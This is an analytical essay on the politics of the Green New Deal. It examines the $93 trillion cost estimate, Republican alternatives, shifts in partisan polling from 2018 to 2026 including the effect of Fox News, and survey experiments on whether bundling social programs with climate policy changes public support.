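Trump put a price on the Green New Deal two weeks before the best-known estimate of its cost appeared. On February 8, Brian Riedl of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, listed some of its programs on Twitter and wrote that he had "no idea" of the total but that it must be heading toward $100 trillion. A few days later, Trump told a rally in El Paso that Democrats wanted to spend $100 trillion. Naked Capitalism's *Who's Behind Trump's Claim Green New Deal Will Cost $100 Trillion* (2019) traces Trump's figure to Riedl's tweet.

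Republican senators preferred the figure of $93 trillion, which did come from a study. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank led by former Congressional Budget Office director Douglas Holtz-Eakin, published *The Green New Deal* on February 25. The study estimated the cost of six items from 2020 to 2029. The totals and percentages in the table are calculated from its figures.

| Item | Low estimate ($ trillion) | High estimate ($ trillion) | Share of low total | Share of high total |
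|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal health care | 36.0 | 36.0 | 70% | 39% |
| Job guarantee | 6.8 | 44.6 | 13% | 48% |
| Low-carbon electricity grid | 5.4 | 5.4 | 11% | 6% |
| Green housing | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3% | 5% |
| Net-zero transport | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3% | 3% |
| Food security | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| **Total** | **51.1** | **92.9** | | |

Health care and the job guarantee make up 84% of the low cost estimate and 87% of the high one. The grid, transport and housing items total $8.3 trillion to $12.3 trillion. Adding health care and the job guarantee therefore made the whole package six to eight times as expensive as the climate program alone.

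The job guarantee also explains most of the gap between $51 trillion and $93 trillion. The analysts assumed that each public job would cost $56,000 a year. For the low figure, they assumed the government would hire enough unemployed and underemployed people to lower a broad measure of unemployment to 1.5%, or about 10 million people. For the high figure, they also assumed that everyone earning less than $625 a week would leave for a public job. At $56,000 each, that means about 64 million public jobs, or roughly four for every ten Americans then employed. Dean Baker estimated 20 to 30 million jobs, which at the same cost per job would bring the program's cost to around $11 trillion to $17 trillion over the decade.

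Most of the $36 trillion estimated for health care would replace money Americans were already spending, about $3.6 trillion a year through taxes, premiums and out-of-pocket payments. The analysts started from an estimate of Bernie Sanders's 2016 Medicare for All plan and counted all insurance-related costs as federal spending. Such a plan would require very large new taxes, which is a legitimate objection, but families would no longer pay premiums. The resolution also asked only for "high-quality health care" for everyone, which Congress could provide more cheaply than through a single government insurer.

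The transport figure depends on the withdrawn fact sheet. The analysts priced enough high-speed rail to make air travel unnecessary, at $1.1 trillion to $2.5 trillion for the track alone, but the resolution lists high-speed rail as one of several investments and sets no amount. They may have priced the grid too low, because they assumed no new transmission lines and only four hours of battery storage. They also noted that some items overlapped, such as guaranteed jobs at good pay, which would reduce the need for help with food and housing. They still priced each item separately, so adding them up would count some costs twice.

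The study did not add up its estimates. Holtz-Eakin stressed this to Politico, which called the $93 trillion figure "bogus," and told its reporter that any precision beyond "billions or trillions" was illusory. This defense is a little thin, because a press release on the day of publication, *AAF Experts Analyze Proposals in Green New Deal* (2019), gave subtotals for the "green agenda" and the "economic agenda," so readers only had to add the two. Natter (2019) reported the full range that same day in Bloomberg's *The Green New Deal Would Cost $93 Trillion, Ocasio-Cortez Critics Say*.

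Critics also objected that the study left out benefits, such as avoided storm damage, and didn't separate public from private spending. The Harvard economist Robert Stavins told Politico that any estimate for a list of long-term goals would be exceptionally speculative. In *Analyzing the Green New Deal*, American Action Forum agreed that it had ignored benefits but argued that a plan backed by several presidential candidates deserved scrutiny, and that the cost would safely be in the tens of trillions of dollars. It called the job guarantee relatively straightforward to estimate, but its high figure was more than six times its low one, which suggests otherwise. Waldman (2019), in *Group tied to shadowy network created $93T estimate*, pointed to the group's links with a political arm and a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections). Those links may explain why the group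 published so quickly, but the estimate is flawed regardless of them.

By the time of the Senate vote, Republicans had dropped the range and the caveats. Barrasso and Cornyn both told the Senate that the plan would cost each family about $65,000 a year. Cornyn added that Texans could face electric bills as high as $3,800 a year. The think tank's February study had estimated that the average household would spend about $295 more a year on electricity, and called even that scenario optimistic.

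The sponsors could have limited the damage by publishing a cost estimate and a way to pay for it. Greg Carlock of Data for Progress, who had helped write the 2018 blueprint, told Politico that everyone knew there was a vacuum. He thought the American Action Forum had filled it in a "mean-spirited way."

### Republican alternatives

Several Republicans offered their own proposals. Lamar Alexander of Tennessee told the Senate the day before the vote that humans were causing climate change, and called for a "new Manhattan Project" for clean energy research. Barrasso pointed to bills he had worked on with Democrats to support carbon capture and advanced nuclear reactors. Representative Matt Gaetz of Florida introduced a "Green Real Deal" on April 3, which backed federal investment in carbon capture and low-emission energy but set no targets or dates.

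In May, the American Action Forum published another study, covering only the electricity and transport policies. In *Comparing the Benefits and Costs of Notable Climate Policies*, Rossetti (2019) used the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the damage from each additional ton of emissions, and concluded that the policies would cost several times more than the benefits they could bring. He thought a revenue-neutral carbon tax, which returns the money it raises, was more likely to be worth its cost. Axios' *Conservative group projects big price tags for Green New Deal* (2019) reports the study's estimate for the electricity changes as more than $2,500 per household per year. This is over eight times the February figure, though the two estimates probably cover different things.

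These alternatives suggest that the job guarantee and health care were not Republicans' main objections to the Green New Deal. If they had been, Republicans would probably have proposed the same emissions targets without the social programs. Instead, Gaetz, Alexander and Barrasso proposed spending on technology and avoided deadlines, and Barrasso explicitly rejected both taxation and regulation. Rossetti was willing to put a price on carbon, but Republican leaders in Congress were not.

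Republican voters were less uniform. In Morning Consult's *Voters Embrace Tenets of Dueling Climate Resolutions* (2019), a poll of 1,998 registered voters, 47% of Republicans supported Gaetz's Green Real Deal and 25% supported the Green New Deal. But 39% of Republicans also thought it important for Congress to set a date for phasing out fossil fuels, which the Green Real Deal did not do. This worried some Republican strategists. One, Alex Conant, told Politico that his party was excited to talk about climate change for the first time because it could "point out how silly Democrats are being," but that it would eventually need solutions of its own.

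### The label in 2020 and the Texas blackouts

Republicans had forced the Senate vote partly to make the Green New Deal a wedge issue in the 2020 elections, according to Fox Business' *The Latest*. State parties repeated the early attacks long after the fact sheet was gone. In September 2019, the Virginia Republican Party still had a web page about a Democratic agenda of "getting rid of farting cows and airplanes." PolitiFact listed the page as a source for a fact-check.

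Joe Biden was a difficult target because he had never backed the whole package. His first climate plan, in June 2019, called the Green New Deal a "crucial framework." In July 2020 he proposed spending $2 trillion over four years and making electricity carbon-free by 2035. He kept the parts of the package closest to the energy transition, such as union jobs and investment in disadvantaged communities. He left out the job guarantee, and his separate health plan kept private insurance.

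People on both sides treated Biden's agenda as a Green New Deal anyway. Data for Progress wrote approvingly that it had the "markings" of one. A conservative article, reposted by several websites and linked from Bradley's page, claimed that Biden had "pretty much caved" to Ocasio-Cortez's vision. At the first presidential debate, on September 29, Trump again said the Green New Deal would cost $100 trillion. Biden answered that it wasn't his plan and that he didn't support it, but in the same exchange he said it would pay for itself. His denial was also less convincing because his running mate, Kamala Harris, had cosponsored the resolution. Biden won, but so many other things affected the election that the result can't show whether the label lost him votes.

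In February 2021, a month after Joe Biden took office, a winter storm left more than four million homes and businesses in Texas without electricity. Governor Greg Abbott told Fox News that wind and solar had shut down and that this showed the Green New Deal would be "a deadly deal" for the country. Congress had not enacted a Green New Deal, and gas, coal and nuclear plants accounted for more of the lost capacity than wind and solar did. Abbott acknowledged the next day that the cold had disrupted every source of power in the state.

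Abbott was adapting an argument that Republicans had already made in the Senate. Cornyn had said in March 2019 that Texas got about 19% of its energy from renewables and needed other plants for times without sun or wind. The argument has some merit, since a grid that relies heavily on wind and sun needs storage or backup. But it is an objection to the clause on clean power, and Abbott could have made it in the same words if the resolution had never mentioned jobs or health care.

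### Whether a narrower plan would have escaped

Critics of bundling can cite the $93 trillion figure as proof that the sponsors made their plan easier to attack. Defenders reply that Republicans had attacked every serious climate proposal, however narrow. In 2009 they called cap-and-trade "cap and tax" and said it would cost the average household about $3,100 a year, a figure they derived from an MIT study whose author publicly disputed their reading. A widely used study from the American Council for Capital Formation, a business-backed group, put the lost economic growth at $3.1 trillion between 2012 and 2030, according to Politico. In July 2018, before most Americans had heard of the Green New Deal, House Republicans passed a nonbinding resolution that condemned a carbon tax as harmful to the economy. The vote was symbolic, like the one McConnell arranged eight months later, but the carbon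 tax had no social programs attached.

Republicans would very probably have attacked an energy-only plan, and they would have had a large cost figure to cite. The three green items in the American Action Forum's estimate come to about $6,000 to $9,000 per household per year, two to three times the "cap and tax" figure. When Markey challenged the $93 trillion estimate on the Senate floor, Thom Tillis of North Carolina answered that he didn't care whether the cost was $93 trillion, $43 trillion or $10 trillion, because all of them were unsustainable. If voters also react the same way to any cost this large, health care and the job guarantee added less to the attack than their 87% share of the estimate suggests.

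The most memorable ridicule was also about the climate part of the plan. Cows produce methane and planes burn fuel, so any plan to reach net-zero emissions in ten years would have to deal with both, and a careless staffer could have written the same sentence about cows and planes for an energy bill. Republicans also attacked the added programs, using phrases such as "unwilling to work," and those programs made it easier to call the plan socialist.

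Bundling climate policy with economic programs probably made Republicans more eager for the fight. They had wanted to stop cap-and-trade because it had passed the House and might become law. They made an effort to bring the Green New Deal to a floor vote because it had no chance of passing and divided Democrats. But an energy-only plan with the same ten-year target would also have divided Democrats, since Senator Joe Manchin represented a coal state and the energy unions objected mainly to the effect on their members' jobs.

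Some modest, narrow climate measures passed with Republican support in these years. Barrasso and Carper cooperated on carbon capture and nuclear power, and Congress had already enacted some of this work without a national campaign against it. During the March debate, Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat from Rhode Island, asked Barrasso how much carbon capture could do, since industry leaders had told him they hoped to capture 1% of emissions. When Barrasso said the technology had improved a great deal, Whitehouse replied that he was "interested in the other 99 percent."

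## How opinion divided by party, 2018–2025

Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities surveyed registered voters before and after the first Republican campaign against the Green New Deal. They surveyed 966 between November 28 and December 11, 2018, about two months before the resolution, and another 1,097 between March 29 and April 9, 2019, starting three days after the Senate vote, according to Business Insider India's *Conservative Republicans have heard a lot about Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's Green New Deal* (2019). Abel Gustafson of Yale and his colleagues published the comparison later that year in *Nature Climate Change*.

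At the time of the first survey, 82% of voters had heard "nothing at all" about the Green New Deal, so the researchers showed everyone a short description, which MPR News' *Climate wind shift?* (2018) reprinted. The description began with a claim by "some members of Congress" that the plan would produce jobs and strengthen the economy by speeding up the move from fossil fuels to renewable energy. It then said the plan would generate all of the country's electricity from clean, renewable sources within ten years, upgrade the grid, buildings and transport, increase energy efficiency, invest in green technology research and provide training for green jobs.

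After reading this, 81% of voters supported the idea, 40% strongly and 41% somewhat. Mother Jones' *The Green New Deal Is Really Popular* puts support at 92% among Democrats, 88% among independents and 64% among Republicans, a partisan gap of 28 points.

By April, 59% of voters had heard at least a little about the plan, up from 17%. Democrats liked it about as much as before, but many Republicans had turned against it. The April figures in the table come from Pacific Standard's *Did Fox News Quash Republican Support for the Green New Deal?*

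| Group | Support, December 2018 | Support, April 2019 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 93% | 96% | +3 |
| Moderate and conservative Democrats | 90% | 88% | −2 |
| Moderate and liberal Republicans | 75% | 64% | −11 |
| Conservative Republicans | 57% | 32% | −25 |
| Republicans who watched Fox News more than once a week | 54% | 22% | −32 |
| Other Republicans | 71% | 56% | −15 |

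Reports differ slightly on conservative Republicans' initial support for the Green New Deal. Gizmodo's *Thanks to Fox News, Republicans Now Hate the Green New Deal* reported a 27-point drop, which implies support started at 59%. But *‘The Green New Deal’ as partisan cue* (McConnell 2022) cites the journal article for 57%, and Courthouse News reported a 25-point drop among Republicans, which fits the lower figure. The difference hardly matters for the conclusion, because even if each survey included only 200 conservative Republicans, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about 10 points.

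The subgroup results also imply that about 44% of all Republicans supported the Green New Deal in April. Frequent Fox News viewers made up 35% of the party's voters, and 22% of them supported it, compared with 56% of other Republicans. Weighting moderates and conservatives as in December gives almost the same estimate. Democratic support was still about 92%, so the partisan gap had grown from 28 points to roughly 48.

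In the Gallup polls that Merkley and Stecula cite, the parties were already 49 points apart in 2017 on worrying "a great deal" about climate change. Opinion on the Green New Deal therefore started out much less divided than opinion on climate change, but within four months it was about equally divided. These are different questions, so the match may be partly coincidence. But it fits the idea that the plan avoided the existing party divide only while few people knew whose plan it was.

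The researchers had warned about this in December. They pointed out that their description didn't mention Ocasio-Cortez or any other Democrat, so party cues had probably not yet affected most people's answers. DeSmog's *Green New Deal Has Broad Bipartisan Support* (2019) repeated the warning in January and noted that Fox News and the New York Post had already begun to attack the plan.

The divide seems to have opened quickly and then stopped growing, at least for the rest of 2019. In the spring and fall of that year, the Bucknell Institute for Public Policy asked Americans how well certain phrases described the Green New Deal. In the spring, 53% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans thought that "it is necessary to combat climate change" described it very well (Marrone, 2019, *A Timeline of Public Opinion on the Green New Deal*). By the fall both figures had risen by 12 points, leaving the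 gap at 43. The share of Republicans who thought the phrase didn't fit at all fell from 67% to 55%. The question measures opinion of the plan's purpose, though, and someone could consider the plan necessary and still dislike it.

### Familiarity and Fox News

In the April survey, 85% of Republicans who had heard nothing about the Green New Deal supported it, compared with 4% of those who had heard "a lot." Democrats who had heard "a lot" were slightly more likely to support it than those who had heard nothing (96% versus 89%).

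Hearing about the plan probably explains only part of the 81-point difference among Republicans. In December, when most voters had heard nothing about it, 64% of Republicans supported the plan. Republicans who still knew nothing in April were 21 points more favorable, but the two groups should have been about equally favorable if hearing about the plan were all that mattered. The likeliest explanation is that Republicans who follow politics closely, many of them committed conservatives, had heard about the plan by April, and those who hadn't were less political and more open to it. Courthouse News reports that 38% of conservative Republicans had heard a lot by April, compared with 17% of liberal Democrats.

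The researchers also interviewed different people each time, so they could compare groups but couldn't observe anyone changing his or her mind.

The finding about Fox News has a similar problem. In the week before the Senate vote, Fox ran more prime-time segments on the Green New Deal than CNN and MSNBC combined. Support among Republicans who watched Fox more than once a week fell by 32 points, about twice as much as among other Republicans. But Gustafson and his colleagues acknowledged that frequent viewers may be more engaged in politics and may have heard the same criticism elsewhere, such as on other conservative outlets. They would also have been more likely to hear it from Republican politicians. Frequent viewers were already 17 points less favorable in December, before most of the coverage.

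Suppose, though, that Fox News caused all of the extra fall among its frequent viewers. Without the channel, their support would have dropped by 15 points, as other Republicans' did, and ended at 39% instead of 22%. Frequent viewers made up about a third of the party's voters, so total Republican support would have been about 50% instead of 44%. On this generous assumption, the channel's effect on its regular audience explains about 6 points of a 20-point fall. It may also have influenced people who rarely watched it, through friends or politicians who repeated what they had seen, but the surveys can't measure that.

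Nexus Media News also concluded that the plan would lose Republicans' support once they learned it was a Democratic policy, no matter how Fox covered it. Its article cites polls by Climate Nexus, an affiliated nonprofit, in which the number of Republicans over 55 who strongly opposed the plan nearly tripled between December and March, while young Republicans became only a little more skeptical. Older Republicans watch more cable news, which could explain the difference, but they were also already less worried about climate change.

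### What the description left out

The December survey's description of the Green New Deal covered electricity, buildings, transport, research and job training. It didn't mention a job guarantee, health care or housing, even though Ocasio-Cortez's November draft had already included the first two. The 81% who expressed support were therefore backing an energy program with some job training. Because they weren't asked about the added social programs, the later collapse in Republican support doesn't prove that voters rejected those programs.

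By April, a Republican who followed the news might have learned that the plan included guaranteed jobs and health care. He might also have learned that Ocasio-Cortez sponsored it, that Trump opposed it, or that it would supposedly cost $93 trillion and get rid of cows. If the health care clause lowered support, that would be evidence against bundling, but if Ocasio-Cortez's name did, an energy-only plan she sponsored would probably have lost support too. Voters heard all of this in the same few weeks, so two surveys can't separate the effects, and researchers such as McConnell later turned to experiments that varied the name at random.

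Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, found that more than half of Fox News's segments on the plan in mid-February didn't mention climate change, according to Grist's *Wait, Republicans used to like the Green New Deal*. Most of the discussion was about political wins and losses, so viewers probably learned more about who supported the plan than about how it would work. But hosts also called it socialist, which was partly a criticism of its contents.

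A March 2019 poll gives a rough idea of how a narrower policy would have done. YouGov Blue interviewed 1,025 voters for Data for Progress and the activist group 350 Action. One question described a Green New Deal in which the federal government "creates jobs and invests in low-income communities" by building efficient infrastructure, replacing lead pipes and updating the grid. Data for Progress' *The Green New Deal Is Popular* reports that 87% of Democrats and about 28% of Republicans supported this, a gap of 59 points. Another question asked about prohibiting new fossil fuel plants and pipelines where clean alternatives existed. That proposal had no slogan or social program, but the gap was still 52 points, with 76% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans in favor.

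The comparison is imperfect because a ban is a harsher policy than public investment. But it does show that in early 2019 a climate measure could split the parties by more than 50 points without being bundled with other policies or attached to a famous name.

### How the question changes the answer

In July and August 2019, The Washington Post and KFF, a health policy research organization, asked 2,293 adults whether they supported the Green New Deal. The pollsters at first told them only that it was meant to deal with climate change, and let them answer that they hadn't heard enough to have an opinion. KFF's *Topline The Kaiser Family Foundation Washington Post Climate Change Survey* reports that 20% supported it, 20% opposed it and 60% had no opinion.

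The gap between 81% and 20% support comes mainly from differences in the questions. The public hadn't become less informed in the meantime, since 57% of people in the KFF poll had heard at least a little about the plan, almost the same share as in the Yale–George Mason survey in April. The Yale question included a favorable description, and all four possible answers required people to take a side. The KFF question gave almost no information and let people easily avoid taking a side. A supporter of the plan could fairly cite the 81% as evidence that people like clean energy programs, but it is poor evidence that most Americans had decided they wanted a Green New Deal.

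Among people in the KFF poll who had an opinion of the plan, opponents felt more strongly than supporters. About four in five of the 20% who opposed it did so strongly, compared with two in five of its supporters.

For each of eight effects, the pollsters then asked whether people would support or oppose the Green New Deal if they heard it would have that effect.

| Effect | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
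| Guarantee jobs with good wages for all US workers | 78% | 20% |
| Upgrade all buildings to increase energy efficiency | 70% | 27% |
| Set a goal of 100% zero-emission power within 10 years | 69% | 28% |
| Provide health care for everyone through a new government program | 68% | 30% |
| Spend more on infrastructure to prepare for climate-related disasters | 67% | 31% |
| Result in major new regulations on businesses | 61% | 36% |
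| Reduce the number of coal mining jobs | 55% | 42% |
| Increase federal spending by trillions of dollars | 30% | 67% |

The job guarantee was the most popular item, and health care was about as popular as clean power. This counts against the view that the added programs made an otherwise popular climate plan less popular. But the totals cover the whole public and could hide a wide partisan gap on health care. The pollsters also asked about each effect separately, so the answers don't measure how many people would accept all of them together.

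The answers on regulation are another reason for caution. Few people are likely to have been attracted by major new regulations on businesses, yet 61% said they would support a plan that included them. Many probably meant only that the regulations wouldn't put them off. Some of the 78% who backed a plan with a job guarantee may have felt the same way about the guarantee.

The only clear rejection was over cost. According to a Post headline listed in KFF's *The Kaiser Family Foundation/Washington Post Climate Change Survey*, Americans like the plan's goals but reject paying trillions for them. That is a fair summary, but support depended a lot on who would pay. In the same poll, 68% supported higher taxes on wealthy households to fund emissions cuts, and 60% supported taxes on fossil fuel companies even if energy prices rose. Only 47% would accept a $2 monthly tax on household electric bills,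 and 27% would accept $10. Support for adding to the national debt fell from 41% to 32% after the pollsters told supporters that the debt was already about $22 trillion.

Republicans talked about cost constantly in 2019, but the KFF question can't show whether this changed minds, because it made people think only about trillions of dollars. In *Cost sensitivity, partisan cues, and support for the Green New Deal*, Benegal and Green ran a survey experiment that varied the stated cost of climate proposals from each party. The cost made little difference, while people's own party loyalties mattered more. Perhaps voters object to a large price when a pollster asks about it directly, but give it less attention when they can see which party is proposing the plan.

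Pollsters could also describe the plan in ways that made it sound much less appealing. In August 2019, Rasmussen Reports asked likely voters about a Green New Deal with "a $16 trillion price tag," apparently the figure for Bernie Sanders's version. It also described the plan as factoring climate change into "virtually every area of policy, from immigration to trade to foreign policy and beyond" (Rasmussen Reports, *Questions*, 2019). Someone who liked the Yale paragraph could easily dislike this one, and it would be hard to tell whether the price or the breadth was the reason.

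### Polls from 2024 to 2026

Five years after the resolution, Data for Progress found that 65% of voters supported the Green New Deal agenda after reading a description of it (Adcox and Fraser, *Five Years After Its Introduction*). Support was 85% among Democrats, 64% among independents and 45% among Republicans, a 40-point gap between the parties.

The Republican figure is 17 points higher than in the organization's March 2019 poll. The entire increase could come from how the pollsters asked, since the 2019 question was a single sentence with options for neutral and unsure answers, and in 2024 voters read a description first. Republicans may also have become less opposed, because by 2024 the plan was no longer in the news every night.

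Data for Progress also tested whether support would survive criticism. Voters read a statement from each side, and 59% agreed more with the supporters while 31% agreed more with the opponents. The comparison was uneven, though. In Adcox and Fraser's version of the wording, supporters wanted to put Americans back to work, fight climate change, address social and racial injustice, and reduce pollution and the diseases it causes. Opponents objected only that the plan would waste taxpayers' money and increase the national debt. Their statement left out energy bills, lost jobs and whether the targets were possible, which were the objections that unions and Republican senators had made.

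E&E News' *Green New Deal backers take victory lap* describes Data for Progress as left-leaning, and the organization had published a blueprint for the plan in 2018. That is a reason to read the wording closely and to treat the 65% as roughly the support the plan can get when its supporters choose the words, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

The poll also covered the separate bills that the sponsors and their allies had written by then. Support was 68% for the Green New Deal for Health, 68% for Public Schools, 67% for Public Housing and 63% for Cities, all within three points of the 65% for the whole agenda. Splitting up the package apparently made little difference to its popularity, at least when every piece kept the name and came with a friendly description. Voters who objected to the size of the full program would presumably have preferred the smaller bills, so either few voters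 objected to its size or the descriptions didn't make clear how much bigger the whole agenda was.

In December 2025, the center-left think tank Third Way published a memo whose title claimed that Americans didn't want the Green New Deal. Becker (2025), in *Poll Shows Americans Want Affordable, All-of-the-Above Energy*, reports no poll question about the Green New Deal. She uses the name to mean relying on renewable energy alone, which leaves out the resolution's job guarantee, health care and most of its other provisions. Her main evidence is that 59% of 1,000 likely voters thought a mix of clean energy and fossil fuels was best for US electricity.

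That seems to contradict the KFF poll, in which 69% would support a plan aiming for 100% zero-emission power within ten years. Opinion may have moved in six years, especially as electricity became more expensive. But the questions also differ. People can like a zero-emission goal when it is the only option offered and still prefer a mix when fossil fuels are among the choices. Becker's own results show that wording can matter a lot. Among Republicans, 54% had a favorable view of clean energy when the question included nuclear power with wind and solar, and 37% when it left nuclear out. The 2019 resolution doesn't mention nuclear power, and an explicit endorsement might have won some Republican goodwill, though probably not enough to outweigh everything else.

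President Trump calls the Green New Deal the "Green New Scam" and continues to emphasize its cost. In a spring 2026 Data for Progress poll, only 6% of likely voters chose "an expensive burden on working people" as the phrase that best fit their view of climate policies. Republicans were more likely to call climate action a distraction from more important issues, according to Grist's *Most voters believe climate change threatens the American Dream*.

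Other pollsters have been testing the word "climate" instead of the slogan. The political scientist Matto Mildenberger, a coauthor of the Bergquist study, ran two surveys of about 3,500 people in total in the summer of 2026. Grist's *'Climate hushing' has swept the Democratic Party* reports that about two-thirds of them supported a government program to invest in solar and wind, whether its stated goal was addressing climate change, developing new energy sources or protecting clean air. Around 60% of Republicans were in favor, close to the 64% of Republicans who supported the Green New Deal in December 2018 after reading a paragraph about clean energy, without knowing who had proposed it. Investing in solar and wind is a smaller step than replacing all fossil fuel electricity in ten years, so it should be somewhat easier to support.

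In Deiseroth (2026), *I know a misleading climate poll when I see one*, Danielle Deiseroth, a former executive director of Data for Progress, argues that generic climate messages always test well but that few voters care enough about the issue for such results to help a candidate. Third Way's poll supports her on how much voters care. When asked for their top priorities for elected officials, 2% of voters listed climate change, as did 3% of Democrats.

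## Experiments on bundled climate policy, 2019–2024

The surveys of 2018 and 2019 couldn't show whether the Green New Deal's contents, its sponsors or its supposed cost had put Republicans off. Experimenters can separate these explanations by writing several versions of a plan, randomly assigning each person to read one, and comparing the answers. Because the groups are otherwise alike on average, a large enough difference in support must come from the wording.

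### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two packages whose parts the researchers vary at random. For example, each package might include or omit a job guarantee and raise a household's energy bill by either $10 or $55 a month. A respondent might then choose between a guarantee with a $55 increase and no guarantee with a $10 increase. If people chose 560 of 1,000 packages with a guarantee and 440 of 1,000 without one, the guarantee raised a package's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, from 44% to 56%. This difference is the guarantee's average marginal component effect. High and low energy costs are about equally common among both kinds of package, so they cancel out of the comparison.

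Respondents have to pick one package from every pair, even if they would vote against both, so the average package always gets 50%. A 12-point effect therefore doesn't mean that a bill would gain 12 points in a poll.

A program can have a positive effect on support for a package even if most people don't want the program. Suppose 40 out of 100 people care about the guarantee above everything else. The other 60 would slightly prefer to do without it, but care more about their energy bill. When only one of two packages has the guarantee, the 40 always choose it. The other 60 choose it only when it is also the cheaper package, which happens a quarter of the time, so they add 15 votes on average. The package with the guarantee wins by an average of 55 to 45, although 60 people would rather not have the guarantee. A campaigner looking for committed supporters could use this result, but it would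 badly mislead someone planning a referendum on the guarantee alone.

### Which programs helped

Bergquist and colleagues used this method from June 7 to July 15, 2019, a few months after the Senate vote. They showed 2,476 Americans three pairs of packages each and asked them to choose one from each pair. A package could include an economic program, a social program and a carbon tax, with different uses for the tax revenue. It also listed a monthly increase in household energy costs, an amount of annual government spending, and either Democratic or bipartisan sponsors. The researchers stated the costs and sponsors partly to keep people from guessing them.

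The table gives each program's effect compared with having no program of that type.

| Added program | Effect on a package's chances (points) | Effect among Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee | +12 | No clear change |
| Affordable housing | +11 | No clear change |
| Unionized clean energy jobs | +10 | No clear change |
| $15 minimum wage | +9 | No clear change |
| Free college tuition | +8 | Lower support |
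| Government-run health insurance | +7 | Lower support |
| Retraining for fossil fuel workers | +6 | No clear change |

Every added program raised overall support, although critics of bundling had expected the programs to reduce it. The job guarantee, which critics considered a distraction, raised support the most, and retraining, the program most closely linked to the energy transition, raised it the least. Of the three programs Senator Cornyn had complained about, health care and free college did reduce support among Republicans, but the job guarantee apparently did not.

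Health insurance and free college divided the parties, but they raised support among Black and Hispanic respondents much more than among white ones. Most of the social programs had their strongest effect on people with low incomes. This is some evidence that a broad plan could reach people who don't think of themselves as environmentalists.

Including a carbon tax made packages 4 to 6 points more popular, and how the government used the revenue made no significant difference. Even Republicans didn't prefer a revenue-neutral tax. This is somewhat discouraging for Skocpol's proposal to return the money as equal checks. But she expected people to defend the checks once they received them, and these respondents were only reading about the idea.

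Household energy costs had the largest effects in the experiment. Compared with a $10 monthly increase, a $35 increase lowered a package's chances by 12 points and a $55 increase lowered them by 21. Packages that cost the government $250 billion a year were 4 points less popular than those that cost $100 billion, and $500 billion packages were 9 points less popular. If the effects add up, a job guarantee and affordable housing together would gain 23 points, slightly more than a $55 increase would lose.

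This sum is too favorable to bundling, though, because the researchers varied government spending independently of the programs. That is the right way to measure how people feel about a job guarantee at a given price, but Congress would have to pay for any guarantee it passed. A respondent could see a job guarantee in a package that cost only $100 billion a year. The American Action Forum's low estimate for the guarantee alone works out at $680 billion a year, more than the highest figure any respondent saw. Raising the price from $100 billion to $500 billion would cancel 9 of the guarantee's 12 points, and a realistic price might cancel the rest.

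In a second experiment with the same participants, Bergquist and colleagues varied the climate measures. A clean electricity requirement raised support by 10 or 11 points, about as much as a job guarantee, whichever energy sources counted as clean. An advocate who could add only one popular measure could therefore get a similar gain while staying within energy policy. However, a requirement to eliminate gas-powered cars lowered support in both parties. Closing coal plants by 2030 raised support among Democrats by 9 points and lowered it by about the same amount among Republicans, so a purely environmental measure could also divide the parties.

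### Rating a climate policy alone and in a bundle

Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, used a simpler design and got much less encouraging results. In August and September 2021 they took a sample of 2,521 US adults, with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, and randomly assigned them to five groups. One group rated four climate policies alone: a carbon tax that returned its revenue in monthly checks, federal funding for energy research, tax incentives for renewable energy and efficiency, and a requirement for 80% carbon-free electricity by 2030. The other four groups rated the same policies, each with one addition.

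For some people, the addition was upgrades to roads, bridges and railways, and for others it was a pause on new rules from the Environmental Protection Agency. For the economic redistribution group, it was a tax increase on households earning over $400,000, monthly cash payments to citizens, a public health insurance option, or support for union jobs in clean energy. For the social justice group, it was a commission to monitor how policies affect disadvantaged people, a similar commission specifically for women and racial minorities, or a rule giving at least a quarter of new infrastructure contracts to businesses owned by women or minorities.

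Strong opposition counted as 0, slight opposition as 0.33, slight support as 0.67 and strong support as 1. The table combines the average changes in support with the gap between liberals and conservatives. The gap excludes people who called themselves only "somewhat" liberal or conservative, as it did in Marshall and colleagues' analysis.

| Version | Change in overall support | Liberals' average | Conservatives' average | Gap | p-value for change in gap |
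|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate policies alone | – | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.27 | – |
| With economic redistribution | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| With infrastructure | −0.01 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| With social justice | −0.05 | 0.725 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| With a pause on EPA rules | −0.08 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.004 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a change in the gap at least this large if the addition had no effect on it. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and only the EPA pause's effect on the gap meets that standard. The EPA pause (p < 0.001) and social justice (p < 0.01) significantly affected overall support, while redistribution and infrastructure did not.

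Each step on the scale is a third of a point, so a fall of 0.05 is equivalent to about 15% of people moving down one step, for example from slight support to slight opposition. A fall of 0.08 is equivalent to about 24% doing so.

The EPA pause was supposed to attract conservatives, and a 2019 carbon tax bill with some support from both parties had included a similar one. The bundle narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives, which could be mistaken for success, but only because liberals liked it less. Strong conservatives didn't like it any more than the climate policies alone, and people who were "somewhat conservative" liked it less.

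Adding social justice to climate policy reduced support among conservatives and didn't raise it among liberals, who presumably agreed with the addition. Marshall and colleagues describe this as increased polarization, but the evidence for a wider gap between the two groups is suggestive at best (p = 0.08). The evidence that overall support fell is stronger.

This experiment suggests that people may give the parts of a package they dislike more weight than the parts they like. If voters reject packages over a single objection, even a bundle of two popular measures will win less support than its sponsors hope. The respondents seem to have been closer to doing this than to backing any package with something in it for them.

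### Why the two studies differ

Economic programs raised a climate package's chance of being chosen by 6 to 12 points in Bergquist and colleagues' experiment, while redistribution had no effect on support in Marshall and colleagues'. Much of this difference probably comes from how people answered, since the first experiment had them choose between packages and the second had them rate their support on a scale with four answers. Someone might slightly support a climate bill both with and without affordable housing, but pick the one with housing if she sees them side by side. A forced choice counts her mild preference as a full vote, while the scale would miss it because she would give both bills the same answer.

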